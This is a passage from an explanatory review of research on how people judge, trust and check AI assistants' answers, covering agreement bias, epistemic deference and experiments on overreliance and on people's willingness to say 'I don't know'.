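The formula assumes two possible answers. When a question asks for a name or a date, two people who are both wrong seldom give the same answer, so agreement is roughly a × b. A user who knows nothing about the subject still can't use agreement to judge an adviser, because their own accuracy is close to zero and they will almost never agree with any adviser, good or bad.

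People can judge an adviser better by giving more weight to the questions they feel sure about. If a user is 80% sure of an answer, and that confidence is justified, an adviser who disagrees has a 20% chance of being right. If the user is only 55% sure, the chance is 45%, and the disagreement hardly counts against the adviser. This method lets people discover that an adviser is better than they are, because a very good adviser will agree with nearly all the answers that people have good reason to be sure of.

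Pescetelli and Yeung tested these ideas with a simple visual task. Two boxes of dots appeared on a screen for about a sixth of a second, and participants chose the one with more dots. The program adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. After each choice, participants heard the recorded opinion of one of several advisers and could change their answer. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no such feedback. The researchers asked participants how much they trusted each adviser, and measured each adviser's influence by how far the advice shifted participants' confidence.

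The first experiment had 46 participants. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated to the participants' own. Participants trusted the more accurate advisers more, and feedback did not reliably change this. In the group without feedback, the difference in trust ratings between more and less accurate advisers fell just short of statistical significance, but the more accurate advisers had more influence.

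The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement. One adviser was right 60% of the time but agreed with participants 80% of the time, because it gave the same wrong answer on about five in six of their mistakes. Another was right 80% of the time but agreed with them 60% of the time. Without feedback, people's trust ratings depended on how often an adviser agreed with them and showed no effect of accuracy. The advisers' influence depended on both, but more on agreement. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, although people still gave somewhat higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often.

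In the third experiment, all the advisers were right 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often, but on different questions. One was more likely to confirm right answers that participants felt sure of. Another was more likely to confirm right answers they doubted, which is more useful because people may abandon those answers. Participants who got feedback had more trust in the more useful adviser. Those without feedback gave their highest ratings to the adviser that confirmed what they were sure of, although its lead over the more useful one was not statistically reliable.

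### The same habit with AI predictions

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked whether people judge AI tools in the same way. Their participants read 22 details about a speed dater and their date, such as their ages and how attractive the speed dater had found the date. They predicted whether the speed dater would want to see the date again, saw a model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. The events were real, so the researchers knew the outcomes.

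In the first experiment, 301 people began with 20 cases that people in a pilot study had felt sure about. The model gave the pilot's majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group, but it was right on 70% in every group. This was possible because most people in the pilot had been confidently wrong about six of the cases. Participants didn't learn any outcomes. They then predicted ten cases that people had felt unsure about, and the model gave every group the same advice. Participants whose model had agreed with them most were more likely to switch to its prediction than those whose model had agreed least, and the trend was similar whether the prediction was right or wrong. People also thought that a model that agreed with them more was more accurate and competent.

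In the second experiment, the researchers told 466 new participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been either 50% or 80% accurate on those cases, but not which predictions had been wrong. Even so, participants' reliance now depended on the model's accuracy, and the researchers found no overall effect of how often it had agreed with them earlier. Participants who learned that their model was 80% accurate still rated it as more competent if it had agreed with them more often, but they did not follow it more.

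The third experiment, again without feedback, varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing on cases they felt sure about reduced their reliance, but only if they had also felt sure about the cases on which they agreed. This result is weaker than the other two because the amount of agreement turned out to differ between groups. The researchers evened it out by analyzing only 308 of the 402 participants, but excluding people this way can make groups differ in other respects.

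People don't always rely on an algorithm more when it agrees with them more often. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022), 493 people predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. On ten hard cases, an algorithm matched each participant's own prediction one, five or nine times. Among people who got no feedback, those with five matches relied on the algorithm somewhat more than those with one, but those with nine relied on it no more than those with five. Participants were correct on only 45% of the hard cases, so by the formula they could learn almost nothing about the algorithm from its agreement, and they were right not to rely on it more. But without feedback, agreement made them more confident in their own predictions, which was no better justified than relying more on the algorithm would have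 been.

Feedback can raise or lower trust. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, it reduced reliance on an algorithm that was right about two-thirds of the time. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports two speed-dating experiments with a total of 1,511 people, using an AI that was more accurate on average than they were. Seeing the real outcomes made people follow the AI more, and had a larger and more reliable effect than explanations of its predictions, but people's own accuracy improved only modestly.

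### When the user and the tool make the same mistakes

Agreement between a user and a tool is most misleading when their mistakes are related. Suppose a user answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and one tool gives the same answer as the user every time. A second tool, whose mistakes are unrelated to the user's, is right 90% of the time but agrees with the user on only 66% of questions. A user who judged the tools by agreement would prefer the first, even though it can't correct any of their mistakes and the second gives the right answer to nine in ten of the questions they get wrong.

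An assistant and its user can make the same mistake because people and language models learn from many of the same texts. Suppose a country has changed its visa rules, but most web pages still give the old ones. A traveler who remembers the old rule asks an assistant, and it gives the same rule. The traveler is now surer of the rule and also thinks better of the assistant. The assistant's agreement is even weaker evidence that the rule is correct if the traveler stated it in the question.

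People and models make similar mistakes on some tasks. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models questions about everyday cause and effect, and the models tended to do worse on the questions that people got wrong. But two of the strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, were right 90% and 87% of the time, compared with 71% for people, and their results matched people's less closely. Better models may therefore share fewer of their users' mistakes. A user who judges a model by how often it agrees with them would then count some of its correct answers as mistakes.

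Pescetelli and Yeung give the example of someone at a blind tasting who is wrongly certain that a wine is expensive. That person will think anyone who disagrees knows nothing about wine, even an excellent sommelier. In the researchers' computer simulations, simulated people who judged advisers this way and seldom got feedback came to trust others with the same bias over time. When they could choose whom to consult, they chose those people more often, and in some runs the bias became extreme.

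### Testing an assistant on what you know

People often advise new users to try an assistant on a subject they know well. The formula partly supports this advice. If users know all the answers, a equals 1 and the rate of agreement is exactly the assistant's accuracy on those questions. But the result is hard to apply to questions whose answers they don't know.

Most people test a tool with only a few questions. If it gets five out of five right, its true error rate on such questions could still be as high as 45% by the usual 95% standard. If it gets 20 out of 20 right, the rate could still be as high as 14%. A short test can expose a very bad tool, but it can't show that a tool is good enough for a question about medicines.

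Success on one question also may not predict success on another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants to estimate how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 tasks. Participants usually kept their estimate when the two questions were picked at random. They changed it when the questions seemed related, and were more likely to change it after a wrong answer than after a right one.

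Some of these inferences were reasonable but wrong. People who saw a model answer an economics problem that involved a calculation became more confident that it could do plain arithmetic. But Meta's Llama-2 70B got the economics problem right and the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of which soccer players had swapped positions in one puzzle but failed on another with nearly identical wording.

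Vafa and colleagues show how users' inferences about a model's abilities can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is normally easier. The second model's user may reasonably conclude that it can do all three, and will then get wrong answers to every single-variable problem. The first model's user asks it only for arithmetic and gets no wrong answers.

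The researchers then compared eight models using estimates of what people would believe about each. GPT-4 scored best if users relied on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, but worst if they required 99% confidence. This reversal is weaker evidence than the examples, because the eight scores at the 99% level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and a program trained on the survey responses estimated the beliefs.

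### Why easy questions are not a safe zone

When people judge a tool by what it has done, they take into account how hard the questions look. A person who can solve a difficult equation can nearly always add, so people naturally expect the same of an assistant. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this expectation with 414 problems from school mathematics tests. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for people, and was no more likely to fail on the problems people found hard. Participants expected it to do worse on those problems, and they lowered their opinion of it most when it failed on one that people find easy.

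A second experiment showed that people can keep this expectation even after a good deal of feedback. Dreyfuss and Raux used a set of easy problems, which people got right 78% of the time and the AI 66%, and a set of hard problems, which people got right 23% of the time and the AI again 66%. Participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The best policy was to use people for the easy set and the AI for the hard one. But 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for both sets when it had a name and seemed to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box."

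The same expectation can make people reject a good tool. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents wrong answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives advice about pregnancy and children. All the answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make, such as being asked which brand of car seat to buy and explaining where to install one. Others were odd, such as replying with advice about baby food. Afterwards, 49% of parents who had seen the more understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who had seen the odd ones. Yet Dewey usually gave useful answers, and an odd mistake did not mean that its other answers were bad.

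Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models, released between 2020 and 2023, on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. The models generally made more mistakes on questions people considered harder, but with few exceptions, users could not count on a right answer even to the easiest questions. A model that could add very long numbers might fail at 3,913 + 92. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. The newer models also declined fewer questions, so users got plausible wrong answers where older models would have given no usable answer.

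Models now make far fewer errors on easy questions, as the best models' results on Kelly and colleagues' exam show. But how hard people find a question may also have become a worse guide to the errors that remain. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that as models reason for longer, they solve more of the problems people find hard, and human difficulty predicts their failures less well. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared models with Korean students who had taken the same national mathematics exams. Extra reasoning changed both how many questions the models solved and which ones. The models' failures matched the students' more closely in some model families than in others.

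Asking the assistant how hard it finds a question doesn't solve the problem. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam before trying to solve them. They could pick out the very hardest, but otherwise their ratings barely predicted whether they would succeed. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on problems the model had rated as easy.

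Users can still learn something about a tool by asking questions they already know the answers to, if those questions closely resemble the ones they plan to ask. Someone moving to a new town could ask about the recycling rules in their old town before asking about the new one, since both answers depend on local web pages that may be out of date. A test on the capitals of Europe would be much less informative. Even a close match can mislead, because one town may have a clear, current website and the other may not.

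### The case for trusting without checking

People rely on others for most of what they believe and don't usually consider this a failing. The philosopher John Hardwig defended the practice in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, although he had not gathered the evidence and could not have assessed all of it. He argued that a person who has good reason to think someone else has good reasons for a belief also has good reason to hold it. A layperson who insists on working everything out alone will often hold less well-founded beliefs than one who defers to experts.

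Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper by 99 authors, which reported how long a type of subatomic particle lasts. The work took many years of combined labor and several specialties, and no single author could have done or fully checked all of it. If a person had to hold all the evidence to know the result, nobody would know it.

Hardwig argued that a person can reasonably accept an answer they can't check, but only from a source they have good reason to trust. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could have such a reason. He imagined a novice facing two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use, and an AI assistant offers some version of each.

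| Goldman's evidence | What an assistant offers |
|---|---|
| The arguments each expert gives, and how well they answer objections | Fluent arguments, whether the answer is right or wrong |
| Agreement from other experts | Answers from other models, which often share its mistakes |
| Other experts' assessments, including credentials | Published test results |
| Signs of interests and biases | What the public knows about the company, but little about how its interests affect a given answer |
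| The expert's past record | Earlier answers that the user checked or that events settled |

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and another ignores them. Goldman thought this difference could be some evidence of knowledge, but warned that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. His warning applies even more strongly to AI assistants, which can produce a polished reply to almost any objection. Doyle's chatbot, for example, supported its wrong answer about the album cover with accurate details about the band.

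Goldman also explains why the number of people who agree can be misleading. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone, because they would agree whether the guru was right or wrong. Followers who would sometimes notice a mistake add evidence, and the more independent they are, the more they add. Other models fall somewhere between these two kinds of follower.

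Goldman argues that a novice can judge an expert's record because some claims the novice can't check when they are made become checkable later. Most people can't work out whether an astronomer is right that an eclipse will be visible from a certain town on a certain day many years from now, but on that day anyone in the town can see whether it happens. Similarly, a person who knows nothing about air conditioners can tell whether one works after a repair. An expert who is often right about such things probably has knowledge that most people lack, which is a reason to believe the expert's other claims in the same field.

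Users can build a record of this kind by writing down an assistant's answers to questions that events will settle, such as how long a permit will take to arrive or whether a new part will stop a leak. This avoids the circularity of counting agreements, because the outcome doesn't depend on what the user believed. But it covers only questions that events settle, and a good record on household repairs is a poor guide to an assistant's answers about history. Companies also replace their models often, while a doctor's skills change more slowly, so a record of an assistant's answers built up over a year may describe several models.

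Published test results are probably the best of the five for most users. The testers know the right answers and ask far more questions than any one user could. Lu and Yin's second experiment suggests that people will use such results if they have them. But the results are averages, so a user still has to decide whether they fit the question at hand.

### Fields where no outsider can test expertise

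Goldman's method works only if a novice can recognize some of the results. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), considers fields where novices can't recognize any. Anyone can see whether an engineer's bridge stays up, but someone with poor taste in poetry can't use poems to find out who has good taste, because judging the poems requires good taste. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders have no test for expertise in it and it isn't connected to another field that has one. Moral and aesthetic judgment are his main candidates.

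Nguyen worries that people's mistakes in choosing advisers in these fields can compound, though he doesn't conclude that they can never find good ones. A person with slightly bad judgment chooses advisers who share it, learns from them, and then uses the resulting, slightly worse judgment to choose the next advisers. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. Something similar happened in Pescetelli and Yeung's simulations when feedback was rare and people chose whom to consult, but in the fields Nguyen discusses, people never get feedback.

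Someone who asks an assistant whether a poem is good, or whether they treated a friend fairly, can judge the answer only by whether it seems right to them. Their record of the tool's accuracy is therefore a count of how often it agreed with them. Published tests also help less here, because the graders need the same judgment that the test is supposed to measure. Most questions about medicine or law are different. A patient may be unable to test a diagnosis, but some medical treatments visibly work, and some outsiders can test the people who test doctors.

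### Whether an assistant can be an authority

Philosophers disagree about whether Hardwig's reasoning extends to AI. One objection is that a language model has no beliefs, and so has no reasons for them. In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that these models produce text without any concern for whether it is true, which is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt meant by "bullshit". A doctor who is unsure has a reason to find out or to admit it, but on their view a language model has nothing comparable.

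In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald rejects the argument that an authority must have beliefs and intend to pass them on, and concludes that AI systems can be authorities. People already rely on thermometers because they are accurate, even though thermometers have no concern for the truth. This comparison answers the objection about beliefs, but manufacturers test a thermometer over the range of temperatures printed on it, and a user can see when a reading is near the limit. An assistant's answers don't come with a range like that, and the research on difficulty suggests that users can't easily work one out for themselves.

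People who accept that an AI system can be an authority may still disagree about how far to defer to it. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), Benjamin Lange thinks users should treat an AI's answer as one piece of evidence among others. He argues against the view that an authority's judgment should replace the user's own reasons, partly because AI systems can fail without any sign of failure.

The two views can lead to quite different conclusions. Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain mushroom is edible, and an assistant that is right 90% of the time on such questions says that it is. If the assistant's judgment replaces the user's, the chance is 90%. If the user combines the two by the rules of probability, it is 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 79%. Neither figure is nearly high enough to justify eating the mushroom. A user with no opinion would start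 at 50% and reach 90% on both views. Lange's advice therefore protects people who already know something about the subject, but makes no difference to those who don't. Their conclusion depends on whether 90% is the right figure for that kind of question.

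## What people do with answers they cannot check

A user who knew exactly how often an assistant was right might still accept its wrong answers. Researchers study this by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers from an AI tool and recording which ones they accept.

### Sorting accepted and rejected answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

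In the first of their three experiments, 359 people tried seven puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the others could open a chat with ChatGPT beside each puzzle. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation either way. Participants opened the chat for slightly more than half of the puzzles, and this is what they did with the answers they got:

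| Chatbot's answer | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.7% | 7.3% (underreliance) |
| Wrong | 79.8% (overreliance) | 20.2% |

The gap between the two acceptance rates, here 12.9 percentage points, is a simple measure of discrimination. A person who sorted the answers perfectly would score 100. Someone who accepts every answer has no underreliance, and someone who rejects every answer has no overreliance, but both score zero.

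A gap of 12.9 points is small. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and at these rates people's judgment would lower that share only to about 46% among the answers they accepted.

The harm each mistake does also depends on how often the tool is right. If people treated a tool that is right 95% of the time in the same way, they would accept a wrong answer on 4.0% of questions and reject a right one on 6.9%. Underreliance would then be the more common mistake, although the table makes overreliance look like the main problem.

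The 79.8% figure covers only the puzzles for which people opened the chat, presumably because they wanted help. Across all the puzzles for which the chat had a wrong answer, including those where people never opened it, they took that answer from the chat about 42% of the time. Some of them would have given the same tempting answer without help, so the chat did not always change their answer.

People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, which gives a better baseline for estimating the harm from wrong answers. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so wrong answers lowered their success rate by about 14 percentage points. Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, and those who happened to get more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

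Unlike a question about tax law, these puzzles have answers that anyone can check. For the price of the ball, they only need to add two numbers, so only people who did not do the sum missed the errors. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender".

### Why the final score is a poor measure

People who had Shaw and Nave's chatbot could hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Averaged over both kinds of answer, they still solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people who worked alone. Many studies report only how often people end up with the right answer, which here would show only the modest improvement.

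A user's final score combines the tool's accuracy, the user's own ability and the user's skill at choosing between the tool's answer and their own. *In Search of Verifiability* gives an example with two imaginary people who sort images into 1,000 categories. Without help, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI tool is right only 10% of the time, but both can always tell when it is right. They accept its right answers and otherwise rely on themselves, so Avery ends up with 82% and Blake with 55%. They are equally good at judging the tool's answers, so the 27-point difference comes entirely from their own ability.

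Shaw and Nave's third experiment shows the same problem in real data. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When these people opened the chat, they accepted 92.2% of the AI's right answers and 57.7% of its wrong ones. The other participants, when they opened it, accepted 87.6% and 80.0%. Payment and feedback together widened the gap between the two rates from about 8 points to about 35.

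Each participant also did one puzzle without the chatbot. People with payment and feedback solved 64.2% of those puzzles and 63.3% of the ones with the chatbot, so it seems to have made no difference to them. The other group solved 42.4% without it and 49.6% with it. Judged by improvement in the score, the chatbot helped the people who were worse at spotting its errors, because they had more to gain from even a mediocre tool. The scores without the chatbot are rough because each person did only one such puzzle.

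### Grading the outcome or the strategy

If overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, whether someone has overrelied depends on how things turn out. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld object to this definition in *In Search of Verifiability*. They imagine two loan applications identical in every detail, and an AI tool that rates both applicants as unlikely to default. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By this definition, a bank that followed the tool both times relied on it appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, although nobody could have told the cases apart beforehand.

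They prefer to judge reliance by the person's strategy rather than by the outcome. On their definition, a person relies on the tool appropriately by accepting its answer whenever the tool can be expected to do better than the person would. If a person is right 60% of the time and the tool 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should accept the tool's answer, and doing so is good judgment even if that answer turns out to be wrong.

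Both ways of grading are useful. Counting the wrong answers people accept shows how much harm reaches them, but not whether they could have chosen better. Grading their strategies does show this, but researchers must first decide what a person could reasonably expect from the tool. That depends on whether the person knows only the tool's past record or can also recognize cases where it tends to fail. Experienced photographers, for instance, trust a camera's automatic exposure most of the time but override it in snow.

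Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the second approach into a measurement. They look only at cases where the user's own answer differs from the tool's, because otherwise nobody can say whose answer the user chose. The reliance level is the share of those cases in which the user goes with the tool. They then compare four average scores:

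- R₀, the baseline, is the score from always using the tool or always using one's own answers, whichever is better.
- R, the benchmark, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of all the available information in each case.
- Rγ is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get with the same reliance level as the real user.
- B is the real user's score.

The gap between the ideal score and the real one then splits into two parts:

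reliance loss = (R − Rγ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rγ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the tool too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In an invented example, a user and a tool disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The tool is right on 54 of the 60 questions about common products, but only 12 of the 40 about obscure ones. The ideal decision-maker follows the tool on common products and the user on obscure ones, and gets 54 + 28 = 82 right, compared with a baseline of 66 for always following the tool.

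| What the user does | Reliance level | Number right | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the tool on common products only | 60% | 82 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the tool | 100% | 66 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Follows the tool on 60 questions picked at random | 60% | about 53 | 0 | 1.8 |

The user who picks at random has exactly the ideal reliance level and the worst score. The user who always follows the tool overrelies on it by Guo and colleagues' definition, but gets 13 more questions right than the random picker. Persuading that user to follow the tool less often would lower their score unless they also learned which answers to reject.

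The method requires researchers to record people's own answers before showing them the tool's, as Lu and Yin did with their speed-dating predictions. Shaw and Nave did not, but their averages allow a rough calculation. Someone who always followed the chatbot would have solved about 50% of the puzzles, and someone who always knew whether to trust the chatbot or themselves would have solved about 73%. The participants solved 51%, so they got only about a twentieth of the possible benefit from choosing case by case.

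### When people could say "I don't know"

Most experiments require participants to answer every question, but outside the laboratory people can decline, which is often the wisest response to a question they can't settle. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people in total, that tested whether having an AI tool changes people's decision to answer or decline.

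Every participant got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would tend to make up an answer. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong. Participants could leave a question blank or say that they didn't know, and a hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

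In the first experiment, some participants could send each question to the model before answering. They declined to answer 6% of the time, compared with 36% for people without the model. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had saved from the model and got much the same result.

The third and fourth of the five experiments added payments. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. In the third experiment, the researchers also asked people how confident they were. In the fourth, they dropped the confidence question, which might have encouraged guessing, and reminded people of the payments every time. The fifth experiment showed the AI's answer automatically, as search engines now often do, so nobody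 could avoid it.

| Experiment | People | Payment for accuracy | Declined to answer: without AI, with AI | Answered correctly: without AI, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36%, 6% | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44%, 3% | – |
| 2 | 812 in all | No | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21%, 2% | 33%, 17% |
| 3 | 843 in all | No | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41%, 8% | 27%, 16% |
| 4 | 853 in all | No | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% |
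| 4 | | Yes | 39%, 7% | 27%, 14% |

When there was no payment, people with the AI answered more questions but got only 9.2% of all questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The fall in right answers is more revealing than the fall in "I don't know", because some people must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. If they had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, they would have turned blanks into wrong answers and kept their right ones.

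Their confidence, however, rose with AI. Without payment, people rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average when they had no AI and 76 when they did, although they were right only a tenth of the time with AI.

Payment helped a little. People who could choose whether to consult the AI did so on fewer questions when money was at stake, 4.9 out of six instead of 5.4 in one experiment and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the next. When the AI was available, payment raised the share of right answers by five to seven percentage points. In the last two experiments, it also made people with the AI somewhat more willing to decline to answer, but they still declined far less often than people without it.

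Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would do less to encourage declining when the AI was available, but they found no sign of this. Payment and the AI each had a separate effect, and the AI's was much larger.

In experiment 2, paid participants with the AI were right 17% of the time and wrong about 81% of the time, so they lost an average of 38 cents over the six questions. Those without it lost 8 cents, and declining every question would have cost nothing.

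Unrequested advice did at least as much harm as requested advice. Without payment, people who were automatically shown the AI's answers declined 1% of the time and got 7% of the questions right. People therefore don't have to seek help to be affected, and the AI summary above search results may affect even those who never open a chatbot.

The participants could have looked up the film details elsewhere, but the researchers did not record whether anyone did. The payments were small, and all the questions were of the same kind. Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers by as much.

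### Choosing a car and describing symptoms

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a task closer to everyday use than film trivia. It asked 90 people to choose delivery vehicles by picking, from each of five pairs of SUVs, the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023.

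On the first four pairs, both groups were right more than 90% of the time, and the AI group took about half as long. The researchers chose the fifth pair because the model tended to get it wrong. It often gave the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up, when the task called for the seats to be down. Accuracy on that pair was 93% with the search engine and 47% with the AI tool.

A figure for the wrong seat position is a hard error to notice because it is a real measurement of the right car. Only someone who knows roughly how much a 4Runner holds would find it too small. Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 sent a single query about the last pair of cars, and 23 of those 30 got a wrong answer and chose the wrong car. All 11 people who sent four or more queries got accurate answers and chose correctly. Nobody who got a wrong answer asked about one of the cars or measurements again.

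The people who used the AI tool rated its results as reliable as the other group rated the search engine's, and they enjoyed the task much more. The company behind such a tool would therefore not have been able to detect the problem from satisfaction ratings.

A second experiment used an older model and included a group who saw plain answers like those in the first experiment. Nineteen of them asked the tool for a full comparison on two tasks in a row. All 19 chose correctly on the first task, where the tool's answer was right, and wrongly on the second, where it was wrong. Only two asked a useful follow-up question on each task. One would expect these equal rates if nothing in the answers distinguished the right one from the wrong one.

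With medical questions, people can do worse using a chatbot than the chatbot does alone, a difficulty that the table of accepted and rejected answers doesn't capture. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify a relevant condition and decide what to do about it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) summarizes the results. The chatbots alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose an appropriate course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same chatbots did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively, and did no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home.

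A chatbot that does well with a complete description of a case may do worse when a worried person leaves out a symptom. If it then gives a wrong answer, the person has no right answer to reject. The gap is therefore not necessarily evidence of massive underreliance, in which people ignore good advice. Blanchard and colleagues attribute it to both a breakdown in the interaction and errors by the models. To separate the two, researchers have to read the conversations and mark whether the right condition ever came up. The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are well behind current models.

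### What people say they do

People describe themselves as more careful than these experiments suggest. In May 2025, Google and the Ad Council, a nonprofit that produces public service advertising, surveyed 1,503 Americans about generative AI. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, report that 70% thought it made mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about whether, why and how they checked its results, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. Another 24% said they checked rarely or never.

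These answers don't necessarily contradict the experiments. Someone who checks one answer in twenty can truthfully say that they check sometimes. "Checking" can also mean rereading an answer to see whether it makes sense, which exposes only visible errors. About a quarter of the 890 mentioned comparing the results with another source. Others may have done so without mentioning it, since many replies were short.

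Why people check may matter more than how often. In the survey, 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious, seemed absurd or contradicted what they knew. This is a sensible way to catch visible errors, but it would miss a wrong deadline or cargo space figure that seemed plausible. Kelley and colleagues point out this weakness. Other people said they checked when the topic was important or when a mistake would embarrass them at work. This works better for hidden errors, because users can judge the stakes even when they cannot judge the answer.

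Some people who did not check answers said they used AI only for entertainment or other unimportant things, and some said that checking would defeat the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Others said they trusted AI because it drew on the whole internet, but that does not guarantee that any particular answer is right.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, which was wrong half of the time. Participants could look things up, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited, so the study did not have to rely on their own accounts of what they did. Some people checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended more on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, than on anything about the answer.

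The term "underreliance" is better reserved for cases where people turn down right answers. Yazan and colleagues also apply it to constant checking, but a person who looks up a right answer and then accepts it has lost some time without rejecting anything.

People who checked answers with another AI tool were more accurate, but people who checked with ordinary web search were not. This is a correlation, so the people who used a second AI tool may have differed in other ways. The researchers' answer key also went out of date. Suriname had the most forest per person when they ran the experiment, but Guyana had overtaken it by late November.

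### Doubting, checking and relying

Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that researchers often treat as one: whether a person doubts an answer, meaning they recognize that it could be wrong or needs checking; whether they check it against another source, which may or may not reveal the error; and whether they let the answer affect their decision. An experiment that records only whether people accepted a wrong answer can't show at which of these points things went wrong.

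People can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it against the wrong page and feel reassured. They can also reject an answer out of general distrust, without checking it or knowing what is wrong with it.

The distinction matters because the same rate of overreliance can have different causes. Suppose 40% of users doubt a certain wrong answer, half of those check it, and 60% of the checks find the error. If users reject the answer only when they find the error, then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12% reject it and 88% accept it. Making everyone doubt the answer would lower acceptance to 70%. But if the subject is so specialized that only 5% of checks find the error, acceptance would still be 97.5% even if everyone doubted the answer. Users would then need a better way to check, and more doubt would mostly waste their time.

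Researchers have mostly measured reliance, the last step after doubt and checking. Of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table, all examine reliance, six examine checking and two examine doubt. Even when an experiment is designed to make people more doubtful, researchers often infer that it worked from a change in people's final decisions. People's satisfaction and confidence are poor substitutes, as Spatharioti and colleagues' ratings show, and logs of what people do are better. In one study in the review, 77 people used a chatbot that gave some plausible misinformation. Those who accepted more of it tended to paste in whole paragraphs and to start without reading the task carefully.

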